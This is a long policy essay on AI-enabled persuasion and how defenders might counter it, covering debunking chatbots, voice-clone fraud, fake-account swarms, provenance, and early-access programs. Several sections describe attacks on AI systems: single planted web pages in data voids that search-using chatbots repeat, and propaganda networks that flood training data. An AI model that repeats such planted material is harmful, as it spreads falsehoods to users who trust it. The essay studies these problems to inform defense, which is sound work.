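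In 2026 the journal *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about errors in it. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, writes that the screening of participants didn't match the published description and that a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. The corrected data that Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September include 2,044 believers with complete ratings, and the main results are the same. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the findings in two experiments of their own.

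### Why the conversations work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested what causes the effect by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In the first experiment, GPT-4 talked with 1,290 believers, whose confidence averaged 82 points at the start.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs and doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 |
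| The AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers present it as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers reveal the AI's aim beforehand | 9.1 |
| The AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

*Selected versions, from Costello and colleagues.*

Only the version without facts did clearly worse. In that version the model said the theory was false, then relied on analogies, stories and sympathy for the people affected, such as the victims of 9/11. The experiment could detect only differences larger than half the standard effect, so warmth or eloquence may still help a little.

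The short replies contained about a third fewer claims and worked at least as well. In the political experiments, by contrast, more claims were associated with more persuasion. Someone who believes a conspiracy theory for a particular reason may mainly need the fact that rebuts that reason.

In the second experiment, GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.6 points in conversation and by 11.8 points with a single message tailored to the person, compared with a 1.4-point drop in the control group. After adjustment, the single message had about 79 percent of the conversation's effect, though the true figure could plausibly be from 58 to 101 percent. A single message is much easier to deliver than a conversation, but the sender still has to know why the person believes the theory.

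Newer models are not clearly better at correcting false beliefs. Belief fell by about 20 percent of its starting value with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, 14 percent with GPT-4 in the first of the new experiments and 18 percent with GPT-5.2. The samples and screening differed, so this isn't a proper comparison of models. But if facts cause most of the reduction in belief, making a model more persuasive may not help much when it can already supply the relevant facts.

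### Harder cases

The Kennedy assassination was the most common subject in 2024, and few people today have much at stake in it. Later experiments targeted beliefs that matter more to the people who hold them. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 Americans who endorsed such a theory. Their belief fell substantially, and those who had disliked Jews became more favorable toward them. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Tailoring the arguments to a person's values worked no better than tailoring the information. The strongest deniers changed most, perhaps partly because they had the most room to change.

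Health beliefs seem to be harder to shift. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people debate theories about COVID-19 with a chatbot. Confidence in the theories fell by 7 points when the researchers described the chatbot as AI, and by nearly twice as much when they passed it off as a person, such as a journalist or a student. They excluded 87 people who doubted this story, which may have made the human label look more effective than it was. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the label made little difference for conspiracy theories in general.

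A health agency shouldn't try to get the larger effect, because it would have to lie about who is speaking, as covert operators do, and people who found out would have good reason to distrust it. So the 7-point figure is more relevant for defenders.

New events pose another difficulty because little reliable information exists at first. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 American adults in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) reports that chatbots can reduce belief in conspiracy theories that are still emerging. Defenders needed a good model and current information in the days after the shooting. A head start months earlier would have helped them little, because nobody could have collected the facts in advance.

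### The people who won't talk

All of these participants had agreed to take a survey without knowing it would concern conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. But in the GPT-5.2 experiment, 5 percent of the people assigned to the debunking conversation dropped out, compared with under 1 percent of those who only had to read a message. Those who dropped out may well be the people who most dislike being corrected.

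Outside a paid survey, far more people would refuse the conversation. Suppose a public agency texts 100,000 believers and 1.7 percent reply, the same rate as in the campaign that Tadepalli cites. If the conversation lowers belief by 13 points among those who reply, the average across all 100,000 falls by about 0.2 points. So defenders have the same trouble getting attention as attackers do.

Distrust of AI probably makes this worse. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that people who trusted AI less also changed their minds less, though belief still fell by more than 10 points among those with fairly low trust. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, Wang (2026) had Americans check climate claims with ChatGPT. People who already accepted the scientific consensus gave higher credibility ratings, so this kind of fact-check may appeal most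 to people who have little need of it.

*A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) draws on an analysis of the 2024 transcripts. Resistance was common among the participants most invested in a theory, and some dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." In the GPT-5.2 experiment, people who considered the theory very important to their worldview still moved by an average of 9.8 points relative to the control group, compared with 14.7 for everyone else. These findings are compatible because an average can include some people who don't move at all. Those people may be the ones most likely to act on the belief.

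### Does practice with AI teach people anything?

A chatbot would be more useful if people learned from it to judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people for a month. Participants judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and then judged new ones alone. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent with the AI's help. But by the fourth week, their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3 percent lower than at the start, mainly because they missed more fakes.

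The study had only 67 participants, so the size of the decline is uncertain, but they showed no sign of learning. This chatbot's task was to argue for the right answer, and participants may have come to rely on it. A tutor that made them find the evidence themselves might teach them more.

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most direct test of what people gain from early access to a persuasive AI. After AI had beaten the elite debaters, 43 of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which gave them more help than most real defenders could expect from a developer. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

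After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19 percent longer and made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation. But their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The debaters had seen exactly what the AI did but couldn't type fast enough to copy it. They tied with it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, and an attacker has no reason to accept such limits.

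The experiment tested rival persuaders, however, not listeners' resistance. Someone who has practiced against an AI may be harder to convince because they have learned to slow the conversation down and ask for missing context. They might also learn as little as the participants who discussed headlines for a month. For defenders who argue with people in writing, such as health workers answering questions about vaccines, the result suggests that using the AI would help more than studying it.

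### Fact-checks and Community Notes

Fact-checkers can use AI to pick out claims, search for evidence and draft a verdict. This saves a lot of time, but a person still has to check the verdict. When Rani and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search on 55 news items, it misjudged 6, or 11 percent. Current models should do better, though breaking news will remain difficult when there is little reliable material to search.

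Chatbot errors matter because users may not notice them. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even if its answers are badly wrong. Tools for verifying the answers can restore some skepticism.

AI fact-checks on social media can reach people who would never start a conversation with a debunking chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people already bring AI into public political arguments, for example by asking the chatbot Grok on X whether a post is true. Everyone who reads the thread can see the answer.

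Since 2025, X has also let AI programs draft Community Notes, though human users still have to approve them. AI can write more notes than volunteers can, and sooner, but the human raters remain a bottleneck. If they receive ten times as many drafts, they could have more than they can handle, like the open-source maintainers who received too many reports.

Delay makes a note less effective because a false post may get most of its attention early. Suppose a post would get 10,000 reposts without a note, and a note halves the reposts that come after it. If the note appears after 8,000 reposts, it prevents 1,000. If it appears after 4,000, it prevents 3,000. A more persuasive note that cuts later reposts by 60 percent would prevent only 1,200 if it appeared after 8,000. So platforms would gain more from faster ratings than from more persuasive notes.

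Corrections may also change what people share. In experiments where models both promoted and debunked conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues found that debunking had a large positive effect on the mock social media posts that participants wrote. A two-sentence note would probably have a smaller effect, since those participants had just finished a whole conversation.

### Early access or broad access?

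Debunking chatbots, fact-checks and Community Notes are most useful while a false claim is spreading, and many people need them, including the doctors, teachers, local reporters and relatives who have to answer such claims. If only 50 vetted organizations have the best model, everyone else has to use an older one. Attackers also don't have the new model during an exclusive period, so there is less to correct. A software patch written during that period keeps working afterwards, but most conversations that correct a false belief have to happen after the claim appears. These tools are therefore a better argument for giving defenders broad access during an attack than for giving a few of them exclusive access beforehand.

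The best counterargument is that tools take months to build and test. A health agency has to connect its chatbot to reliable sources, try it in several languages, measure how often it is wrong and make sure that hostile users can't get it to endorse the theory it is meant to correct. It also needs rules for the transcripts because, as Wardle and colleagues point out, people disclose personal matters in these conversations. If the agency begins on the day the new model is released to the public, attackers may have the model for months before the chatbot is ready.

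This is a good reason to start early, but the agency can do most of the work with a public model. Even GPT-4 Turbo had a large effect on conspiracy beliefs. When a better model comes out, the agency can switch to it and repeat the accuracy tests, which should take much less time than building the tool. Early access would shorten the final tests, and a few weeks of it might be enough.

Defenders would need the new model much more if older ones couldn't correct the false beliefs it creates. A developer could test this before release with volunteers who agree to the risk of being misled. The new model would argue for a false claim, then half the volunteers would get a correction from a public model and half from the new one. If both corrections worked equally well, the developer would have little reason to give debunkers the new model first.

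## Which channels of influence can be secured in advance?

The systems through which influence reaches people have owners who can change how those systems work, although nobody can patch the people themselves. For example, a bank chooses how to identify its customers, and an AI developer chooses how its chatbot handles an unreliable website. Owners can often make these choices without judging anybody's opinions.

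### Impersonation

Some banks recognize customers by voiceprint, a stored pattern of the customer's voice. This assumes that nobody else can reproduce the voice, which stopped being true when voice cloning became cheap. OpenAI warned banks of this when it restricted Voice Engine. A bank can instead rely on something a voice doesn't reveal, such as a cryptographic key stored on the customer's phone. Better cloning won't defeat the key, though a fraudster may still talk the customer into approving a payment.

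Other replacements may not last as long. Many banks also check how a customer types, but PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes fraud that imitates a familiar customer's voice and an ordinary typing pace. Any check based on resemblance to the customer gets weaker as imitation improves. Regulation may not push banks toward the stronger checks either. In *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, Jakimenko (2026) criticizes the EU's AI Act for lacking rules on identity verification.

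The largest losses come from deceiving people who control a company's payments. The Arup employee who sent $25 million at first suspected a phishing email, according to Hong Kong police, but a video call with fake colleagues removed that doubt.

A more recent fraud cost about four times as much. In February 2026, Paolo Molesini, then chairman of the Italian private bank Fideuram, got a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Carlo Messina, the chief executive of its parent company. It asked for urgent transfers to save a deal abroad, according to Forbes Italia's *Fideuram, 95 milioni trasferiti dopo un falso messaggio del ceo Messina* (2026). The fraudsters also used AI to copy a well-known business lawyer's voice. Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange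 the transfers. About €95 million left the bank, and €36 million was still missing in September, according to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026).

The usual call-back rule might not have prevented this, because finance staff would have reached the real Molesini, who would have confirmed the order. Someone needed to call Messina on a number the bank already had. So the rule should require a call to the person whose authority the request ultimately rests on, and it has to apply to the chairman too.

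A rule like this works no matter how good the imitation gets. Its main weakness is that people skip it when a superior tells them a deal is urgent and secret. A company can test this by calling its own staff with cloned voices, and existing tools are good enough for the drill.

But call-backs don't help when the target is the public, because listeners can't all phone the supposed speaker to check. The Russian group behind the Social Research Center also spread a fake recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026).

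### Fake accounts

Platforms can make fake accounts harder to open or look for accounts that work together. To register, users usually have to provide a phone number or solve a puzzle meant to be too hard for computers. But people who run fake accounts can rent phone numbers in bulk, and AI can solve most of the puzzles.

Proof of personhood is a stricter check. An issuer confirms that somebody is a real person who hasn't registered before, and gives them a credential that proves this to a platform without revealing their name. Suppose, using invented prices, that renting a phone number costs 30 cents and paying a stranger to lend you their credential costs $20. Opening 10,000 accounts would then cost $200,000 instead of $3,000. That would stop many operators, though probably not a determined government.

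The check should stay fairly effective over time because it doesn't require anyone to tell AI writing from human writing. But a verified person can still let an AI post from their account all day. Some people won't be able to get a credential, and dissidents may not trust the issuer to keep their identity secret. Platforms can work on these problems without a new model.

Coordinated networks may become harder to detect, but there may still be time to prepare. Older networks often revealed their coordination by repeating the same text or posting at the same moment. The swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about would vary their wording and adapt to the people they talk to, making both clues less useful. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* concludes that their components, such as memory and consistent personas, are already emerging, but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous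 swarms to be in wide use.

Accounts in a swarm still have to serve a shared objective, so they need to promote compatible claims to the same audiences and make their agreement visible. This may leave a pattern even if every post is original. A platform with early access to a new model could run a swarm on a closed copy of its network, with simulated users, and record which patterns remain. Early access would help because an older model might coordinate too clumsily to be a good test.

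This is the best use of early access in any of these channels, but the benefit would be temporary. Once operators learn which patterns get them caught, they will try to avoid those patterns. Unions and fan clubs also coordinate their posts, so a detector can only flag coordinated posts, and someone on the platform's integrity team then has to investigate.

### Provenance and labels

Provenance tools record where a picture or recording came from. Content credentials are signed data attached to a file, stating who made it and how they edited it. A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI generator adds to the image or sound itself.

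Content credentials work only if platforms keep and show them. In October 2025, *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with credentials to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage, and it did so in the video's description. Taking a screenshot also removes credentials. Watermarks survive more editing, but someone who runs an open-weight generator can usually leave them out.

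A missing mark proves little, since most genuine videos don't have one either. Asking a chatbot doesn't help much. The Brennan Center tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that most couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Developers could partly fix this before release by having each chatbot check for its own company's watermark.

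Credentials are more useful for proving that something is genuine. According to NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands*, Russian impersonation of trusted news brands rose by 850 percent in a year. If a broadcaster signed every video it published, a platform could automatically hold back any video with the broadcaster's logo but no signature. Broadcasters and platforms would have to agree to this, but they wouldn't need a more persuasive model.

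People can believe a label saying that AI made a piece of content and still be persuaded by the content. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Some were told that an AI wrote the text, some were told that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. Nearly 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much opinions changed.

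Labels may be more effective against a forged recording of a speech than against a well-argued essay, perhaps because a recording's value as evidence depends on where it came from, while an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

### Chatbots that repeat planted falsehoods

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared of a supposed former student accusing James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. It was probably AI-generated, and researchers linked it to Storm-1516, the Russian campaign behind the fake story about Macron. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it.

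By then the claim had spread beyond X. The next morning, Google's AI Overview and Gemini, as well as Microsoft's Copilot, repeated it to people who asked, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The AI Overview cited sources that didn't mention the matter. The same day, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) reported that the man supposedly shown in the video said it wasn't him.

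Chatbots that search the web are vulnerable to data voids, subjects with little or no reliable information online, because they may find only false claims. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 56 data voids, with a single planted page for each. The planted material appeared in 31 percent of 504 answers. Pages on the least visible sites never appeared, while Gemini picked up those on the most visible sites 78 percent of the time. Breaking news was the most vulnerable subject.

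Only about a quarter of the answers that used or cited a planted page came with a warning. Roughly 22 percent of all answers passed on false material without a warning. Skeptical questions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce how often the false material appeared. Users can't do much to protect themselves, so developers have to protect them.

Chatbots do much better on claims that somebody has already debunked. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard in which six chatbots were asked 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods. On average, the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. They left falsehoods unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both.

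### Are the Russian networks training the models?

Some propaganda seems to be written mainly for machines. The Pravda network, a group of nearly 300 websites that pose as news outlets, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a language model, describes the network's apparent aim as flooding training data rather than attracting readers. Decode39's *Claude’s propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports that 11 of the sites falsely claimed that Human Rights Watch had found that 450 Ukrainians die each month trying to cross a river to avoid the draft.

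In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in a third of their answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found that only 5 percent of 416 answers supported the false claims. Another measure, references to Pravda sites, stood at 8 percent, and those answers usually disputed the claim or called it unverified. Nearly all of these references came in response to narrow questions about topics the mainstream press hadn't covered. Alyukov and colleagues blame these gaps in coverage, known as data voids. They criticize NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting some answers as repeating a claim when they had flagged it as disinformation.

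Their study used only 13 prompts, so 5 percent isn't a reliable estimate either. But the Talarico case also fits their explanation, since the chatbots repeated a claim too new to have been in their training data.

Both explanations may be partly right, and they require different fixes. If the flood of articles affects training, developers can filter them out. *TildeOpen LLM* describes filtering out Russian state propaganda, including the Pravda sites and other domains under EU sanctions. Filtering may matter most in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media made up 0.19 percent of pages in an English web collection in 2025, but 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in a similar collection.

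Li and colleagues also found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 93 percent of the English state media pages in 2025, up from 39 percent in 2013. Much of the recent rise happened because independent broadcasters blocked the programs that collect web pages. They had understandable reasons, but less of the reliable coverage now reaches models. Developers could reverse some of this by paying for access.

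Any list of banned sources will also be disputed. The database that Li and colleagues used reclassified the U.S. Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled in 2025. A developer that filtered by that label would have dropped an outlet it had accepted the year before.

If the problem is data voids, developers need to change how the chatbot searches and how it responds when it finds little information. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) found that models judge political claims well when they have a database of professional fact-checks, but are less reliable with ordinary web search. Even so, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got false answers from several chatbots both before and after it published its own checks. In the first hours of a story like Talarico's, a fact-check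 may not exist yet.

The chatbot then needs a general rule. For example, if an accusation against a named person rests on one anonymous account, the chatbot could state that no reliable source has confirmed it. Such a rule would also work for stories that nobody predicted, whereas operators can get around a list of banned sites by registering new ones. However, the chatbot would sometimes be too cautious about a true story that a small local newspaper broke first.

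Companies have so far corrected some failures after they happened. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them. Such fixes are quick, but each covers one question and comes after people have read the wrong answer. Before release, a developer could test a new chatbot on a closed copy of the web with planted pages. Fact-checkers could help if they had early access to the chatbot, and they wouldn't need permission to use it for persuasion.

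### Which channels come closest to software?

This table applies the six conditions for a useful head start to each channel, starting with the one that fits best.

| Channel | Attackers lack the tool for now | Tests reveal specific weaknesses | Somebody can fix them | The fix reaches most targets | The fix lasts | Clear who the defender is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | No | Yes | Yes, the developer | Yes, all users of that chatbot | Partly | Yes |
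| Payment and identity checks | No | Yes | Yes, each company | Only where companies adopt it | Yes | Yes |
| Fake accounts | Partly | Partly | Yes, the platform | Yes, on that platform | Partly | Mostly |
| Provenance | No | Partly | Only if many companies cooperate | Not yet | Partly | Yes |
| Labels on arguments | No | No | Platforms can add them | Partly | Little effect to begin with | Yes |

One could reasonably put payment checks first, because a good call-back rule outlasts any change a developer can make to a chatbot. Securing chatbots is more like patching software, since one change protects every user at once and nobody has to remember a lesson.

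Early access is least necessary for the channels that are easiest to secure. Voice cloning is already on sale, and planting a false web page requires no AI, so banks and developers have no reason to wait for a new model to start defending against these. Early access could help with fake accounts, because a new model may behave in ways that platforms haven't seen, but the fixes for fake accounts are less durable.

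### What about persuasion in the open?

Even perfectly secure channels would not affect most lawful persuasion. For example, Tuquero (2026) reports in *How James Talarico's opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit released several of the AI-generated ads against Talarico. The group is real and acted openly, so there was no fake account to ban or stolen identity to report.

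This is a serious limitation, because open persuasion worked far better than hidden persuasion in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. Call-back rules or better account checks would do little for someone whose main worry is a wealthy campaign with a superb chatbot.

Still, a security program probably shouldn't try to stop open persuasion, because voters can see who is speaking and opponents can answer. Against Storm-1516, Talarico's side first had to show that the accuser wasn't who he appeared to be. Securing the channels would make that kind of deception harder without restricting what people may argue under their own names.

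It wouldn't help an opponent who can't afford to answer, or whose answers are much less persuasive. Election laws on spending or disclosure could address some of this, though Gallegos and colleagues' results suggest that merely disclosing the use of AI would do little.

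## What would an early-access program contain, and how much would it add?

The published safety rules of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't reserve early access for defenders against persuasion, so anyone designing such a program can copy only the software version.

### What the safety frameworks require

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, treated persuasion as one of the main dangers to test for. Its "Critical" level, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The version that replaced it in April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, tracks only three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it didn't fit the company's definition of severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Updating our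 Preparedness Framework*, the company handles persuasion instead through the Model Spec (its description of how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Experts disagreed about the change, according to Fortune (2025). Mowshowitz agrees that society has to respond to many aspects of persuasion, but doesn't think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. An evaluation generated by OpenAI's own o3 model described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

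In May 2026, OpenAI addressed persuasion again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including influence operations and election interference. It has tiers describing increasingly dangerous models for the other three risks it covers, but not for manipulation, and OpenAI doesn't yet estimate how likely or severe the harm from manipulation would be. The company expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, many of which depend more on distribution than on the model. But monitoring a model's users begins when attackers may already have the model, so it can't help defenders prepare.

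The framework's idea of severe harm also fits persuasion badly. Its example is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. The Fideuram fraud cost about a tenth of that, and a campaign that slowly changes millions of opinions may never produce a single incident.

OpenAI's rules may change again. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version.

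Google added manipulation to its rules in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets an "exploratory" threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, where severe harm could reasonably result. Google recommends protecting such models from theft by insiders and well-funded criminals, but does not recommend the stricter measures it does for models that could automate AI research. It reasons that the harm would come fairly slowly and that "social defenses" could work.

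So Google is counting on someone to build those defenses but doesn't promise the builders early access. If a model crosses the threshold and poses an unmitigated danger to the public, Google aims to inform governments and may also tell other organizations. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the framework, criticizes it for still relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

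Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research. According to the company's July summary of its commitments, it assesses harmful manipulation under a separate framework that it wrote to comply with California's law and other regulations. The law that Anthropic proposed in June names four catastrophic risks, and persuasion isn't one of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

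OpenAI and Anthropic both include manipulation in their documents for regulators, but not among the thresholds in their voluntary ones. Regulation seems to keep it on the list. In Europe, companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or show otherwise that they comply with the AI Act. From August 2026, the European Commission could demand information, access to models or recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). These rules make developers manage the risks of their own models, which is different from equipping outsiders.

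OpenAI wants governments to help equip outsiders against hackers. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which is entirely about cybersecurity, describes a brief "defender's window" and calls for giving defenders advanced AI.

### A registry, tests and disclosure

Ginis and Klein want something similar to protect people from manipulation. Besides their registry of techniques, they propose testing AI models before wide release and setting transparency rules for systems that write for large audiences.

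The registry would be modeled on the public databases of software flaws, where each entry names the affected program and usually a version that fixes the flaw. An entry for a manipulation technique would have to describe the technique, the evidence that it works on people, the models that use it, and a defense that weakens it. An entry on forged messages from a chief executive could cover all four, since the recipient can call the real executive to check. But there would be almost no defense to list for a chatbot that overwhelms people with factual claims.

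In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) recommends K. Melton's classification, which sorts attacks into five levels, from raw perception up to culture. This classification could help organize a registry. One reader of Schneier's blog objected that Melton is not a neurologist, and another warned that testing people's weaknesses can itself become manipulation.

Pre-release tests are more advanced. Ginis and Klein want them to measure flattery, persuasive power and influence on behavior. Google DeepMind (2026) already has a method that covers much of this. The researchers record participants' opinions, then randomly assign them to a comparison without AI, a model explicitly told to steer them, or a model not told to. Afterwards they measure opinions again, observe behavior and debrief everyone. This distinguishes how well a model manipulates from how often it tries to. Attackers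 benefit from a model that manipulates well, because they can instruct it themselves. How often a model tries to manipulate mostly affects ordinary users, and a developer can try to reduce this through training.

Such tests needn't cost much. Suppose individual changes of opinion have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale. Researchers would then need about 2,500 people per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between a new model and an old one. At $5 per participant, testing both models would cost $25,000.

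Testing what happens after six months of daily conversation is much harder. Simulated users could shorten the wait, but nobody knows whether they would respond like real people. A simulation accurate enough to measure influence could also help someone train a more manipulative model. Large AI companies would gain less from such a simulation than outsiders, since they can already observe millions of real users. *Position*, a conference paper arguing that AI research should prioritize cognitive security, proposes developing attacks and defenses together, along with measures of how AI affects people's thinking.

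The transparency rules would apply especially to systems that personalize what they write. Ginis and Klein cite existing protections in children's advertising, financial services and medical claims. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, labeling a message as AI-written did not reduce its effect, so a useful rule would have to make companies disclose more than AI authorship. It could, for example, require a company to tell regulators whether it trains its chatbot to keep people talking or to change how they vote.

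### The Glasswing Standard

The online essay *Proposal* gives a more detailed plan, though it covers AI models in general and doesn't discuss persuasion. It suggests that developers and the government agree on a standard group of organizations that get each new model two to three months early. Each organization would regularly publish whether it thinks the model is safe, using its own definition of "safe". These reports would be only advisory at first. Over time, the public would learn which organizations predict problems well, and governments could then make approval more formal, for instance by requiring a supermajority of the group.

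This plan has an advantage for persuasion because people disagree about what counts as manipulation, and the group wouldn't have to settle on one definition. A child-safety charity could report on flattery while a platform reports on fake accounts. Including child-safety groups might also win the program political support, because many voters worry about chatbots that befriend children but have never worried about superhuman persuaders.

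But a track record requires outcomes that somebody can check. If a company calls a model safe and hackers use it to break into hospitals a month later, everyone can see the mistake. Nobody will know whether a persuasive model caused a half-point shift in public opinion in the year after an organization called it safe.

### Who would use the model, and for what

Outside evaluators could start soonest. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. They work in a secure environment under rules on conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI could add persuasion to their work or bring in another group that knows how to run experiments on people.

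Evaluators should have the model first, because their results determine whether anyone else needs it. One possible schedule, for a program of three months, would be:

1. In the first month, evaluators test whether the new model persuades clearly better than a well-trained open-weight one. If it doesn't, the program ends and the developer releases the model as usual.
2. In the second month, platform teams run the model as a swarm on a closed copy of their network, and fact-checkers and other developers test whether it can get falsehoods past their chatbots.
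3. In the third month, the platforms deploy whatever detectors they have built, and evaluators publish their results without the most useful instructions for attackers.

None of these groups would get to use the model on the public.

### How much would early access add?

Prebunking is the easiest defense to put numbers on. Let r be the share of targets that a lesson reaches, and q the share of the attack's effect that it blocks while fresh. If t months pass between the lesson and the attack, and the protection halves every h months, then

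share of the effect removed = r × q × 2^(−t/h)

Suppose a lesson reaches 20 percent of an attack's targets and at first blocks 30 percent of the attack's effect on them. If that protection halves every two months and the attack comes four months after the lesson, a quarter of the protection remains. The lesson then reduces the attack's average effect by 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 1.5 percent. An attack that would have moved average opinion by 10 points moves it by 9.85.

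If early access leads to a better lesson that blocks 40 percent of the effect while fresh, the lesson removes 2 percent of the effect overall, which is half a percentage point more than without early access. By comparison, a software patch on 80 percent of machines removes 80 percent of the attacks that use the flaw, and it still does so years later.

These inputs are all illustrative, but the prebunking experiments give some idea of what is realistic. Google's campaign before the 2024 European elections reached about a quarter of the EU's population. The written lesson about climate science lost more than half its effect within a month, which suggests a half-life of about three weeks. The table changes one or two inputs at a time.

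| Scenario | Lesson made with an older model | Lesson made with early access | Gain from access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.5% | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| Protection halves every three weeks | 0.1% | 0.1% | Under 0.1 points |
| Defenders teach the lesson a week before the attack | 5.5% | 7.3% | 1.8 points |
| The lesson reaches 80 percent of targets | 6.0% | 8.0% | 2.0 points |
| It reaches 80 percent a week before the attack | 22.0% | 29.3% | 7.3 points |

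*Share of the attack's effect removed, using invented inputs.*

The gain is substantial only in the last row, where defenders know when the attack is coming and can reach nearly everyone. An election campaign with a huge advertising budget might come close. But if access raises q by 0.1, it adds at most 10 points, even if the lesson reaches everybody and nobody forgets it. To add 5 points, half of all targets would need completely fresh protection when the attack comes.

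Early access could also make a defense ready sooner. Suppose a defense removes 6 percent of the effect while it is running. If defenders need three months after the release to build it, the defense removes an average of 4.5 percent over the first year. If early access lets them have it running on release day, the defense removes the full 6 percent, a gain of 1.5 percentage points. Defenders who prepare with a public model would already have most of that gain.

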